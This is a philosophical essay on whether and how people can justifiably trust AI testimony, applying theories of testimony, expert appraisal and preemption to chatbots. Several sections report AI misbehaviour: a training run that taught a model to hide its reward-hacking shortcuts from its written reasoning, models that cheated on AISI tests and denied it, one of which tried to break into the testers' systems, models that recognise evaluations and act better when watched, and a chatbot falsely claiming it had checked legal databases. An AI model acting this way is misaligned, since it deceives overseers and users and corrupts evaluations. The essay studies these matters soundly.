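On Burge's theory, it also matters whether hearers know they are dealing with a machine. As Graham explains it, hearers in abnormal conditions are still entitled to believe what they are told, provided they have no reason to think the conditions abnormal. Normal conditions are those in which humans evolved language and in which each person learned it, and until recently that meant talking with other people. So someone who mistakes a machine-written news article for a journalist's work may be entitled to believe it, whereas someone who opens a chatbot knows the source is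 not a person. The position of children who learn to speak partly from machines is less clear.

Burge extended the entitlement to some computers. Duede and Davey, in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, defend this with the example of the four colour theorem, that no map needs more than four colours to keep neighbouring regions distinct. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the theorem to a check of 1,834 graphs, which took a supercomputer more than a month. No human can survey the whole proof. Thomas Tymoczko concluded that belief in the theorem rests on evidence that computers are reliable, as with any scientific instrument. Burge instead compared the program to memory. Mathematicians who remember proving a lemma can use it without first testing their memories. Similarly, Appel and Haken's program carried out their reasoning in steps they understood, so they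 could trust it unless they had reason to think it was malfunctioning.

Duede and Davey do not think this holds for language models, because nobody can say what procedure a trained model follows. They use Burge's comparison with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody understands. A strong record could justify believing the genius, but that is exactly the kind of positive reason a reductionist asks for. But if a transparent program checks the model's proof, mathematicians may rely on the checker by default, even if they can understand neither the model nor the proof.

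A pharmacist's brain is also opaque, so opacity alone cannot rule out a default entitlement to trust AI. But Burge's case for trusting people by default assumes that they are rational and sincere, and it is unclear whether that assumption is justified for AI systems. A proof checker avoids the problem only where there are proofs, and there are none for drug interactions or policy forecasts.

### Training and competition as substitutes

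A better argument for extending the presumption to AI is that, for an anti-reductionist, it is enough that something makes speakers reliable. Even among people, truthfulness may owe more to upbringing, reputation and fear of punishment than to the nature of reason, and hearers do not have to know about any of this. Training for accuracy and competition between developers could make AI reliable too. Developers reward correct answers and advertise falling error rates, and dissatisfied customers can switch to a rival. If that makes the systems reliable, people could believe them by default without knowing about reinforcement learning.

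This is plausible for questions where people soon notice mistakes, such as spelling, arithmetic and common medical queries. It fails elsewhere because developers can reward accuracy in training only if they know the right answer or can check it, and customers leave only over mistakes they notice. On a twenty-year forecast, training and competition put very little pressure on an AI to be right, though they still push it to sound convincing.

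A model that has learned to look things up and admit uncertainty where developers can check its answers may do the same where they cannot, so its accuracy might carry over to those questions. An anti-reductionist can say that users need not know whether it carries over, as long as it does. But until someone has found out, nobody can justifiably say that the presumption holds for these questions. If someone finds that accuracy does carry over, users who learn of the result have positive reasons for trust and don't need the presumption.

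### What users can learn by testing

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot 60 questions about drugs they know well, and it gets all of them right. If its error rate on such questions were 5%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So the nurse has good evidence that the error rate is below 5%. This is the kind of evidence Hume wanted, and it does not depend on the chatbot's word.

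But the nurse can grade only the questions they already know the answers to, and those are mostly about widely discussed drugs, where a model is likely to do best. Suppose the chatbot gets 1% of questions about familiar drugs wrong and 20% of questions about obscure ones. It would get a perfect score on the 60 familiar questions more than half the time (0.99^60 is about 0.55), and the nurse would have learned almost nothing about its error rate on obscure drugs.

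People's competence varies between subjects too, but their honesty varies less. A pharmacist who admits to being unsure about a common drug will probably also admit it about a rare one. We also have long experience of which qualities go together in people. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that chatbots present a new challenge to the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources.

Even a perfect record may not justify trusting an AI on new cases. Duede and Davey imagine a neural network that has never made a mistake about whether a graph can be coloured with four colours. They think its verdict on Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs would strongly support the four-colour theorem. This seems right only if those graphs resemble the test graphs in the ways that affect the network's output, and it is hard to know what those ways are when the network is opaque.

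### Checking one source against another

A user who cannot test an answer can ask a second source. Suppose two AI systems each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently. They will both be right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree they are right in 81 cases out of 82, or about 99%. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 90%. Models trained on much the same text are probably somewhere in between.

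Agreement between AI systems cannot by itself show where they are reliable. Two systems that are right only half the time but make all the same errors agree as often as two perfect ones. Someone eventually has to compare the answers with the facts, including when developers use AI systems to check other AI systems. Relying only on agreement between AI systems is circular in the same way Coady found global reductionism to be.

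Requiring positive reasons only for AI testimony avoids this problem. Global reductionists could not appeal to what other people told them, because they needed to justify relying on any testimony. Someone who doubts only chatbots can still ask pharmacists or read independent test results. One can therefore accept Presumptive Right for people while requiring positive reasons for machines, so long as those reasons do not rest on what machines have said. This position is weaker than strict reductionism, which would rule out even the nurse's test because nurses learn pharmacology from teachers and books. It seems the most sensible view. It allows three-year-olds to learn from their parents, and it is not absurd to think that a child needs a parent's backing before believing a voice assistant.

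This solution depends on people who can check the facts without AI. If the pharmacist looks up the answer in a reference work that another chatbot wrote, or if the testers used a model to decide which answers were correct, then the reasons for trusting the chatbot still depend on AI, and the patient would probably never know.

### Hybrid views

Some philosophers combine the two principles. Fricker has defended the view that adults need positive reasons but young children do not. Lackey requires something of both hearer and speaker. The hearer needs some reasons that do not rest on testimony, but they only have to be good enough that relying on the speaker is not irrational. The speaker must also in fact be reliable. On this view, the traveller's few clues about strangers can be enough, but the finder of the aliens' notebook has no such clues. Critics say that hybrid views inherit some of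 the objections to the original principles or face new ones.

Lackey's view suits AI well because it requires users to have some reason for trust without requiring them to establish how reliable a model is. Oddly, though, it implies that two patients with the same experience of chatbots could read the same answer and only one would be justified in believing it, because only one was using a reliable model. Internalists, who think justification depends on what is accessible to the believer, will object that the patients cannot tell the difference. Externalists think it can depend on facts the believer is unaware of. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, tries to combine the two views and treats justification as distributed across groups of people. One could then say that the patient needs only modest reasons if testers elsewhere have better ones.

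### The drug question and the policy forecast

If Presumptive Right applies to machines, a patient is entitled to believe a chatbot's answer about two drugs unless something counts against it (a defeater). A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is hardly a defeater, because pharmacists can make mistakes too. If the chatbot gave the opposite answer when the patient repeated the question, that would be a defeater.

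A strict reading of Positive Reasons probably rules out the patient's belief, since few patients can test any pharmacology without relying on someone's word. If the patient may use human testimony, a pharmacist's experience with the chatbot or a published test of its answers on drug interactions could be enough. On Lackey's hybrid view, the patient might need only modest evidence, such as having felt the side effects the chatbot described, but the model must also be reliable about interactions. So a patient with modest evidence and an unreliable model is justified under Presumptive Right but not under Lackey's view.

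The minister with a twenty-year forecast is worse off, because nobody has a record of how the system's twenty-year forecasts turned out. There may therefore be no evidence against this one. Under the simple form of Presumptive Right, the minister could then believe it precisely because nobody has been able to check such forecasts. The same is true of a human economist's twenty-year forecast, which suggests that the principle itself is at fault, not just its application to machines.

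Positive Reasons gives the opposite verdict. Good results on one-year forecasts are some evidence, but they come from a different kind of question and justify at most a tentative opinion. The hybrid view gives the minister no usable verdict. The shorter forecasts might make reliance not irrational, but whether the minister is justified would also depend on how reliable the system is over twenty years, which nobody will know in time.

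Goldberg and Henderson's version of Presumptive Right is better than the simple one because it requires the minister to be alert to defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the testimony. For a forecast, these would mostly be bad assumptions. A minister whose advisers have lost, or never had, the skill to spot them could not meet the requirement.

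## How a non-expert can judge an AI system's reliability

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that two drugs are safe together, and a pharmacist says they are not. A default right to believe what we are told doesn't settle which one to trust, because the patient can't believe both. The patient needs evidence about which source is more likely to be right, and has to find it without learning pharmacology.

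The philosopher Alvin Goldman took up this problem for human experts. Hardwig had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that someone who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may still have reasons to think that this expert has better ones than a rival. Goldman lists five possible kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give;
- agreement from other experts;
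- appraisals by people who judge experts, including credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

Magnus reviewed a similar list of methods that people use to judge websites and other unfamiliar sources, and argued that most of them fail for chatbots. The main example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2022, so some of the argument's premises may no longer hold.

### The arguments a source gives

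An expert's argument can help a layperson directly or indirectly. It helps directly if the layperson can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. This is rare, because usually only people in the field can judge most of the premises. It helps indirectly if the way the experts argue shows who knows more. If one expert always has a rebuttal to the other's evidence and the other never does, Goldman thinks a layperson may take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. Quick and smooth replies are a weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can also produce them.

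Chatbots reply quickly and fluently whether or not they are right. Magnus argues that people who can talk like physicists usually know some physics, because they picked up the language while learning the subject, but a language model can learn the style without the substance. This is still true of newer models, which make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are still well written. Rebuttals are not much better evidence of reliability than fluency, because a capable model can probably produce a plausible objection to almost anything on request.

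Many systems now also display a chain of thought, which is text the model generates before its final answer and uses to produce that answer. If this text showed how the system reached its conclusion, a user might be able to judge the system's competence from it. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it does show this, and they have tested its faithfulness in several ways.

One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to plant a mistake in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 13 models on mathematical problems. Planted arithmetic errors reduced the accuracy of small models by 50 to 60%, so their answers depended on the written steps. Larger models were much less affected, but that result is ambiguous because they may have corrected the mistake or reached the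 answer without relying on the written steps.

Another way is to see what models can do without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, gave models mathematical problems to solve without written working. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. A model with this ability hardly needs written steps to answer a question about two common drugs, so any steps it displays may have played little part in the answer. On problems too hard to solve silently, the model has to rely partly on what it writes, so the writing is more informative. But the range of such problems is shrinking. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026)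 conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

Training can also make a model leave things out of its written reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to Google's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), solutions with signs of a shortcut also became 26% more common over the run. In a comparable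 run where the penalty didn't apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably taught the model to stop mentioning them.

This was a small run, not part of any released model, and even at the end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. Displayed reasoning is therefore worth reading. Users should take an admission of guessing seriously, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model didn't guess. The reasons a model gives can also be bad. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models from several developers gave invalid justifications for their actions in simulated tests.

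Displayed reasoning may make users more willing to defer to an AI system. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that displayed reasoning makes a system look like a thinking being to which one could hand over a judgment. If the system also seems more expert than they are, people have a reason to do so. The paper cites earlier work in which the mere presence of an explanation increased trust, even though its content was random. It also points out that users often see only a summary of the reasoning, which may come from a smaller model. However, the paper does not test its argument with an experiment, and it accepts that displayed reasoning does not necessarily increase deference.

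A model's reasons are useful to people who can check them, so Lack and colleagues go too far in concluding that people should be discouraged from asking for reasons at all. If a chatbot explains that two drugs interact because the same liver enzyme breaks down both, a pharmacist can look up the enzyme. The explanation is useful even if it had nothing to do with how the model produced its answer, just as a proof is no worse if the model found the theorem by some other route. Faithfulness to how the model produced its answer matters to people who can't check the reasons and use them to judge the system's competence, and these people are also the most likely to be impressed by a good explanation.

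### Agreement from other sources

A claim doesn't always become more credible when another expert accepts it. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own view.

When two sources that are each right 90% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, they are right about 98.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 90% of the time if one copies the other. If yes and no start out equally likely, a yes from the first source makes the odds 9 to 1 in favor of yes, because the source is nine times as likely to say yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no. An independent second yes multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81 to 1, but a copied yes leaves them at 9 to 1.

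Goldman also shows that a second source's agreement can be worthless even if it doesn't always copy the first. Whether it follows the first source 80% of the time or 40%, its agreement adds nothing if it is just as likely to follow when the first is wrong as when the first is right. A second source helps only if it is less likely to agree when the first is wrong.

Suppose two AI systems fall between one copying the other and the two being independent. Each is right 90% of the time, and the second is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. Then both are right on 85% of questions and both are wrong on 5%, so when they agree, they are right about 94.4% of the time. That is better than one system alone, but the chance of error when they agree is more than four times what it would be if they were independent.

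*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how much errors overlap across more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure doesn't fit directly into the calculation above, because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match. But the results are strong evidence against treating two chatbots as independent, and they suggest that the problem won't go away as models improve.

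A user can't measure these correlations but can often find out where an answer came from. According to Goldman, a second expert can add something by reaching the conclusion through a separate route, such as a different experiment, or by looking for objections to the first expert's reasons. Two chatbots that took their answers from the same web page have not used separate routes, but a chatbot and a pharmacist who consults a professional reference work probably have, as long as the pharmacist didn't also ask a chatbot.

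So the patient should not simply count votes. Suppose three chatbots say the drugs are safe. Each is right 90% of the time, but they all make the same errors. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time, and whose errors are independent of theirs, says the drugs are not safe. Together, the chatbots' answers give odds of 9 to 1 that the drugs are safe, while the pharmacist's answer gives odds of 19 to 1 that they are not, so the pharmacist is more likely to be right, with a probability of 19/28, or about 68%. If the chatbots' errors were independent of one another, their answers would give odds of 729 to 1, and the patient should believe them.

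Magnus objects that consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and that someone who also consults traditional sources doesn't need the chatbot. The example with half the errors in common shows that the first point is roughly right, though the benefit isn't zero. The second is less convincing, because a chatbot can suggest a drug interaction that the patient would never have thought to ask a pharmacist about.

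### Appraisals and credentials

Most people rely on a licence when they choose a doctor, without knowing the doctor's arguments or past results. Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, because those who award them have judged that the candidate has mastered the field's methods and accepts its basic facts. The value of a credential therefore depends on who awards it. Goldman mentions the psychologist Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health profession, where many practitioners had credentials but their expertise was doubtful.

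An AI system's closest equivalent to a credential is its score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Some benchmarks consist of professional exam questions. But a medical exam tests only a small sample of what a doctor can do, and it works because nearly everyone who passes it has been through the same training, where they met patients and learned when to call a colleague. An AI system that passes the same exam may lack abilities that the examiners never thought to test because every human candidate had them.

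Lack and colleagues call the resulting mistake a fallacy of composition, in which users generalise from success at a narrow task to broad competence. They cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI systems had outperformed clinicians. Only a tiny fraction of those studies were designed in a way that could support the claim. The review shows that published comparisons can be poor appraisals of AI systems. It is not evidence that doctors are still better, because it covers older systems and newer ones are much more capable.

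Magnus argues that a chatbot is not the kind of thing that could be an authority, partly because chatbots model only what people write, not the world they write about, and so are indifferent to truth. In 2023 two lawyers filed court papers citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access.

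Part of this is out of date. Many systems can now search databases, and developers train them on tasks where a program checks the result, which directly rewards correct answers. The conclusion also seems too strong in principle. Marchal and colleagues hold that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth, if it reliably tracks the truth. They would base trust on properties people can verify, such as demonstrated competence.

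The lawyer's mistake is still possible, though, because a system that can consult a database doesn't always do so, and its statement that it has checked also needs support. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five leading models AISI tested on computer security tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. A link to the legal database that the lawyer can open is much better evidence than the model's assurance.

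Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click through to its sources. So a summary with links may look better supported than one without, even though hardly anyone has checked whether the sources support it.

### What the developer gains from the answer

When two experts disagree and only one has a reason to mislead, a layperson should trust the other more. Goldman thinks evidence of such a motive is often the easiest kind to get. One study of research on new cancer drugs found that 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company sponsors. The gap could arise without lying, because interests can distort sincere opinions and companies may have chosen to fund research on the drugs that looked most promising.

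A non-expert can ask what an AI system's developer gains from one answer over another. The developer has a stake in questions about its own products, its competitors, or whether governments should regulate AI, but no direct stake in whether two drugs interact. A developer that sells advertising also has a stake in what its users buy. A minister who asks an AI system to forecast the effects of a law on data centres is consulting a system whose developer would be subject to that law.

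A developer's stake in an answer doesn't prove that the answer is biased, because the developer would also need to have influenced the model, deliberately or by accident. Chatbot users know who built the model, just as readers of a drug study can look up who funded the study, but they usually don't know which answers earned the model high ratings in training.

Developers also have an interest in pleasing their users, which can bias the answer to any question. Unlike in an ordinary conflict of interest, the direction of the bias depends on who is asking. A drug company's research is biased the same way for every reader, but a flattering chatbot may tell a landlord and a tenant that each is in the right. A layperson can test for this without knowing the subject. The tenant can describe the same dispute in a new conversation as if they were the landlord. If the chatbot switches sides, neither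 answer deserves much trust.

Comparing systems from different developers can help a non-expert detect bias that serves one developer's interests, but not bias that serves interests they all share. A rival developer has no reason to make its chatbot favour the first company's products. But all developers want satisfied users and gain if people rely more on AI. Goldman worried most about biases that affect a whole field, because a layperson who seeks a second opinion will find the same bias in it.

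### Track record

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of all. A layperson can sometimes judge it without already knowing the right answers, because a question that only experts can answer today may become easy later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such questions right must have some special way of knowing, particularly when there were so many possible answers that a lucky guess was unlikely.

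A non-expert can check some of an AI system's answers by seeing whether they work. A person who can't program can see whether a program runs, and a person who knows nothing about boilers can see whether the suggested repair worked. This method works badly for advice about drug interactions. If a combination harms one patient in a hundred, a patient who takes it and feels fine has learned very little about whether it is safe.

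Users can also test a system on questions they already know the answers to, but a nurse who does this with familiar drugs learns little about the system's reliability on obscure ones. Magnus says it would be a coincidence if an ordinary source's reliability ended exactly where the user's own knowledge did. With chatbots this can easily happen. When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, an obscure label in the philosophy of science, it answered that it had no information. When Magnus first asked about inductive risk, a well-known related topic, it answered well and then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis, which were often terrible. One reply named Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis as two of the three people behind the label, although their names aren't in it.

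Current models would probably handle that example better, especially with web search. The general premise still seems right, because a model's accuracy continues to vary in ways that users find hard to predict, even for a single fact. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, reports on a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university. The researchers tested individual facts to separate what a model has stored from what it can produce. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning for longer recovered up to 65% of the facts that they could not recall directly. So a system's track record with extended reasoning on doesn't show how reliable the same system is with it off.

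A system that is often wrong can still be useful if its stated confidence is a good guide to when it is wrong. A user can test this by keeping a tally. If a chatbot gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 35 are right, its real rate is 70% and the user should discount its confidence. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) tested the probabilities that the model gave to multiple-choice answers. After pretraining, the average gap between those probabilities and the actual rate of being right was under 1 percentage point. After post-training, which turned the model into an assistant, the gap was about 7 points. The model therefore had usable information about its own uncertainty, although post-training made it less accurate. This suggests that Magnus went too far in thinking that a chatbot could not distinguish a conjecture from an assertion, and that its expressions of confidence had nothing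 to do with its claims. But GPT-4 is old, and the report tested internal probabilities rather than confidence stated in words, so a user of a current system still needs the tally.

What a user tells a system can also change how reliable it is. A profile of the user can make the system more agreeable, and bad suggestions can do much more damage. EconoTimes' *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline in Gemini 3.1 Pro Test Score* (2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical computing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro normally completed 67.4% of the tasks, but only 36.0% when the researchers added plausible but wrong advice. A warning to watch for bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

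This experiment measured whether a model follows a proposed method, which is different from flattery, but the practical lesson is similar. A patient who asks "These two are safe together, aren't they?" may get a less reliable answer than one who asks "Do these two interact?" Similarly, someone who seeks a second opinion by pasting one chatbot's answer into another and asking whether it is right may get agreement that adds almost nothing. Asking both the original question is better.

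### Why test scores can mislead

Few users can compile their own record of a system's performance, so most have to rely on published scores. A score can accurately describe how a system performed on a test and still be a poor guide to how it performs in use.

An AI system's test score can overstate its reliability if the test questions leaked into its training data. Suppose 40% of the questions on a test have appeared online with their answers, and a model has memorised all of them. If it gets 70% of the other questions right, it will score 82%, but a user with new questions should expect it to get only 70% right. Human students sometimes see an exam in advance too, but the risk is greater for a model because its training data can include much of the internet.

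Updates are another problem. A score applies to one version of a model, and users often don't know which version they are using. Magnus points out that developers can change a chatbot at any time, even between major releases. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or the developer may have fixed only that answer. Goldman says that if some experts have proved themselves, their trainees probably have comparable abilities. Updates make it harder to infer in the same way that a new model is about as reliable as the developer's last one.

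Models can also cheat on the tests, and a score that includes undetected cheating overstates what the model can do honestly. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds, since it may miss some cases. In one test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve, a model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems.

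Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

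Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves. Anthropic looked for such changes using tools that read a model's internal states. A judge model then rated how strongly each transcript connected awareness of a test to something the model did. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 showed such awareness shaping a concrete choice, up from 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. In cheema's view, Anthropic gives little indication of whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how to correct the results.

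*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line made hardly any difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The post calls its results very tentative, and they come from a single line added to a single task, but they are consistent with the newer model behaving better when told that its behaviour is being measured.

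A model's ability to recognise a test matters more for judging its honesty than its factual accuracy. Recognising a test can't give the model pharmacological knowledge it lacks, but it could make the model search more carefully or admit uncertainty more often than it does with patients, who depend on both. Testers could reduce the problem by using questions that real patients have asked, which are hard to tell apart from ordinary use. But these questions don't come with answers, so the testers would need pharmacists to work out the correct ones.

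## How much weight an AI verdict should get against one's own judgment

A junior doctor has good evidence, of the kinds Goldman lists, that an AI system is more reliable than she is about drug interactions. The system's answer is that two drugs are safe together, but she thinks they are not. She could set her own reasons aside and believe the system, or she could treat its answer as strong evidence and weigh it with everything else she knows. Philosophers, who developed both policies with human experts in mind, call the first preemption and the second the total evidence view.

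### The case for replacing one's own reasons

Preemption applies only when the source is an epistemic authority. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, stresses that an authority must be substantially better placed than the hearer, so someone who is right 80% of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Authority also depends on who the hearer is, so most parents are authorities on elementary algebra for their young children, though few are experts.

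The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's belief in a claim replaces the hearer's other reasons for or against it. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey 2018) explains the idea with Zagzebski's example of a red light. A driver who accepts the authority of the law stops because the law requires it. She may also be in a hurry and afraid of a fine, but neither affects her decision. Similarly, a hearer who defers in this way still has her other reasons but doesn't use them.

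The main argument for preemption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski took from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz's example was a decision about whether to sell some shares, with advice from a financial expert. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On questions of a certain kind, the authority is wrong less often than the hearer.
2. The hearer has no other information about which of them is right in a particular case.
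3. If the hearer weighs the authority's verdict against her own, she will follow it in some disagreements and overrule it in others.
4. Where she follows it, she makes mistakes as rarely as the authority does. Where she overrules it, she makes them as often as she would alone.
5. So she matches the authority's accuracy only if she always follows it.
6. So the authority's verdict should replace her own reasons.

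Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashed green 75% of the time and red otherwise. Rats learned to predict green every time and were right 75% of the time. People predicted green only about 75% of the time, which would make them right about 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

This shows that overruling a better source more or less at random is a bad idea. But as Lackey points out, a hearer could always follow the authority without discarding her own reasons, by giving its verdict so much weight that it always outweighs them. She may also be able to tell which disagreements the authority has got wrong. She could then follow it except when she is certain that it is wrong, or when its claim is highly doubtful. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, replies that laypeople are often certain of things that are false, sometimes because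 they know so little about the subject. Whether such exceptions help depends on how often the hearer is right when she feels certain, and she could keep a record of that.

### Objections to preemption

Preemption seems to leave people defenceless against absurd advice. Zagzebski imagines a physician who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for life, and answers that the patient may then stop treating the physician as an authority. But the patient can recognise the advice as absurd only by using what they already know about pills, so Lackey concludes that they are already weighing the physician's word against other evidence.

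In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's answer fails. In his version, an authority's verdict replaces only the reasons that belong to the authority's field. The patient can still point to other doctors who disagree, to a logical mistake, or to findings from other fields. Grundmann also thinks people should not reject an expert's claim merely because it sounds absurd. For example, adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would let it hang about 1.9 metres above the ground all the way round, though most people guess that the gap would be close to zero. Grundmann seems right about this, and an AI system's correct answers will sometimes sound just as absurd.

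Lackey also worries about people who grew up in a cult or a racist movement and sincerely judge that its leaders are their best guides. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities, because they are not in fact better placed, but admits that this doesn't help followers who can't tell. In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, Lackey adds the problem of experts who use their standing to abuse people. Hexsel answers that hearers should defer to what an expert believes, and that an abuser who calls the abuse standard practice is lying. Hexsel's rule gives chatbot users little protection, since they see only the chatbot's answers.

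The most important of Lackey's objections for AI is that someone who relies entirely on one authority has little to fall back on if she later finds it unreliable. While she trusted it, she had no need to gather evidence, hear opposing views or think through what follows from them. Deciding to think for herself again won't be enough, because she still lacks the evidence she needs.

Authorities can also lack information that the hearer has. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully worked out that he should fly part of a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, prescribed 5,500 feet and a different route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, but the story suggests that he had good reasons the instructor didn't know.

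Preemption gives odd results even when the authority agrees with the hearer. Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, imagines someone who has lost his glasses and concludes from a bird's song that it is a red cardinal. His sister knows nothing about birdsong, but she can see the bird and tells him it is a red cardinal. If her word replaces his reasons, he has to stop relying on the song, even though the song and the sighting together make a better case than either alone. Katherine Dormandy, whose argument Jäger summarises, says more generally that an authority's belief supports a claim better when combined with another good reason. Jäger adds that good teachers want pupils to understand which of their own reasons were good and where they went wrong, rather than abandon those reasons.

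### The reply that the expert has already counted one's reasons

The philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann defend preemption in a way that answers several of these objections. In Grundmann's example, a pupil named Sara learns of Einstein's discovery that simultaneity is not absolute. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise, but Einstein knew about everyday experience too and was much better at judging its worth as evidence. If Sara counts that experience again, her confidence will move away from Einstein's, which she has good reason to think fits the evidence better than hers. So she should treat her experience like the red look of an object under a red lamp. The object still looks red, but that is no longer a reason to believe it is red.

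Grundmann attaches three conditions. The hearer must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert is relying on considerations from outside the field, or that the same evidence could reasonably support different conclusions. The red cardinal case fails the first condition, because the sister hasn't considered the song.

Constantin and Grundmann say that a question leaves the expert's domain once a layperson has an equally good way of answering it. When an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, anyone can go outside and look. Jäger objects that on this account the astronomer would lose authority over the question even when people look and see the comet.

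A more serious problem is that an expert can have all the evidence and still misjudge it. In *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, Leonard (2025) imagines that a physician and a medical intern both examine a patient's test results. The intern is good, but less reliable than the physician. If both diagnose the same condition, the patient should be slightly more confident in the diagnosis than if she had heard only from the physician, and slightly less confident if the intern disagrees. Preemption implies that the intern's opinion makes no difference once the physician has spoken. Leonard's view seems right, because even excellent physicians sometimes misread a test, and a second reader will sometimes notice the mistake.

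Keren offers a different defence in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, arguing that to trust people is to see their trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions against them. Parents who install cameras throughout the house don't trust the babysitter. Similarly, a hearer who weighs all the evidence just in case doesn't trust the speaker. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so one can take fewer precautions without giving them all up. There is even less reason to give them all up with AI, since few people think a user wrongs a chatbot by checking its answer.

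### What agreement and disagreement are worth

The junior doctor's own opinion is like the intern's. Suppose that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that both answers are equally likely at the outset. The AI system is right 95% of the time, the doctor is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 100 such cases, the average results are:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
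| AI right | 66.5 | 28.5 |
| AI wrong | 3.5 | 1.5 |

The person and the AI agree in 68 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 66.5 of those, or about 98%. They disagree in the other 32, and the AI is right in 28.5 of those, or about 89%.

Under preemption, the doctor would be 95% confident in the AI's answer every time. She would always choose the more probable answer, as would a doctor who weighed the evidence perfectly. Raz was right that overruling the AI at random does harm. If she sided with herself in a quarter of the disagreements, her accuracy would fall from 95% to just under 89%. Her 95% confidence is correct on average, but it is too low when she and the AI agree and too high when they disagree, because the AI is about five times as likely to be wrong when they disagree as when they agree.

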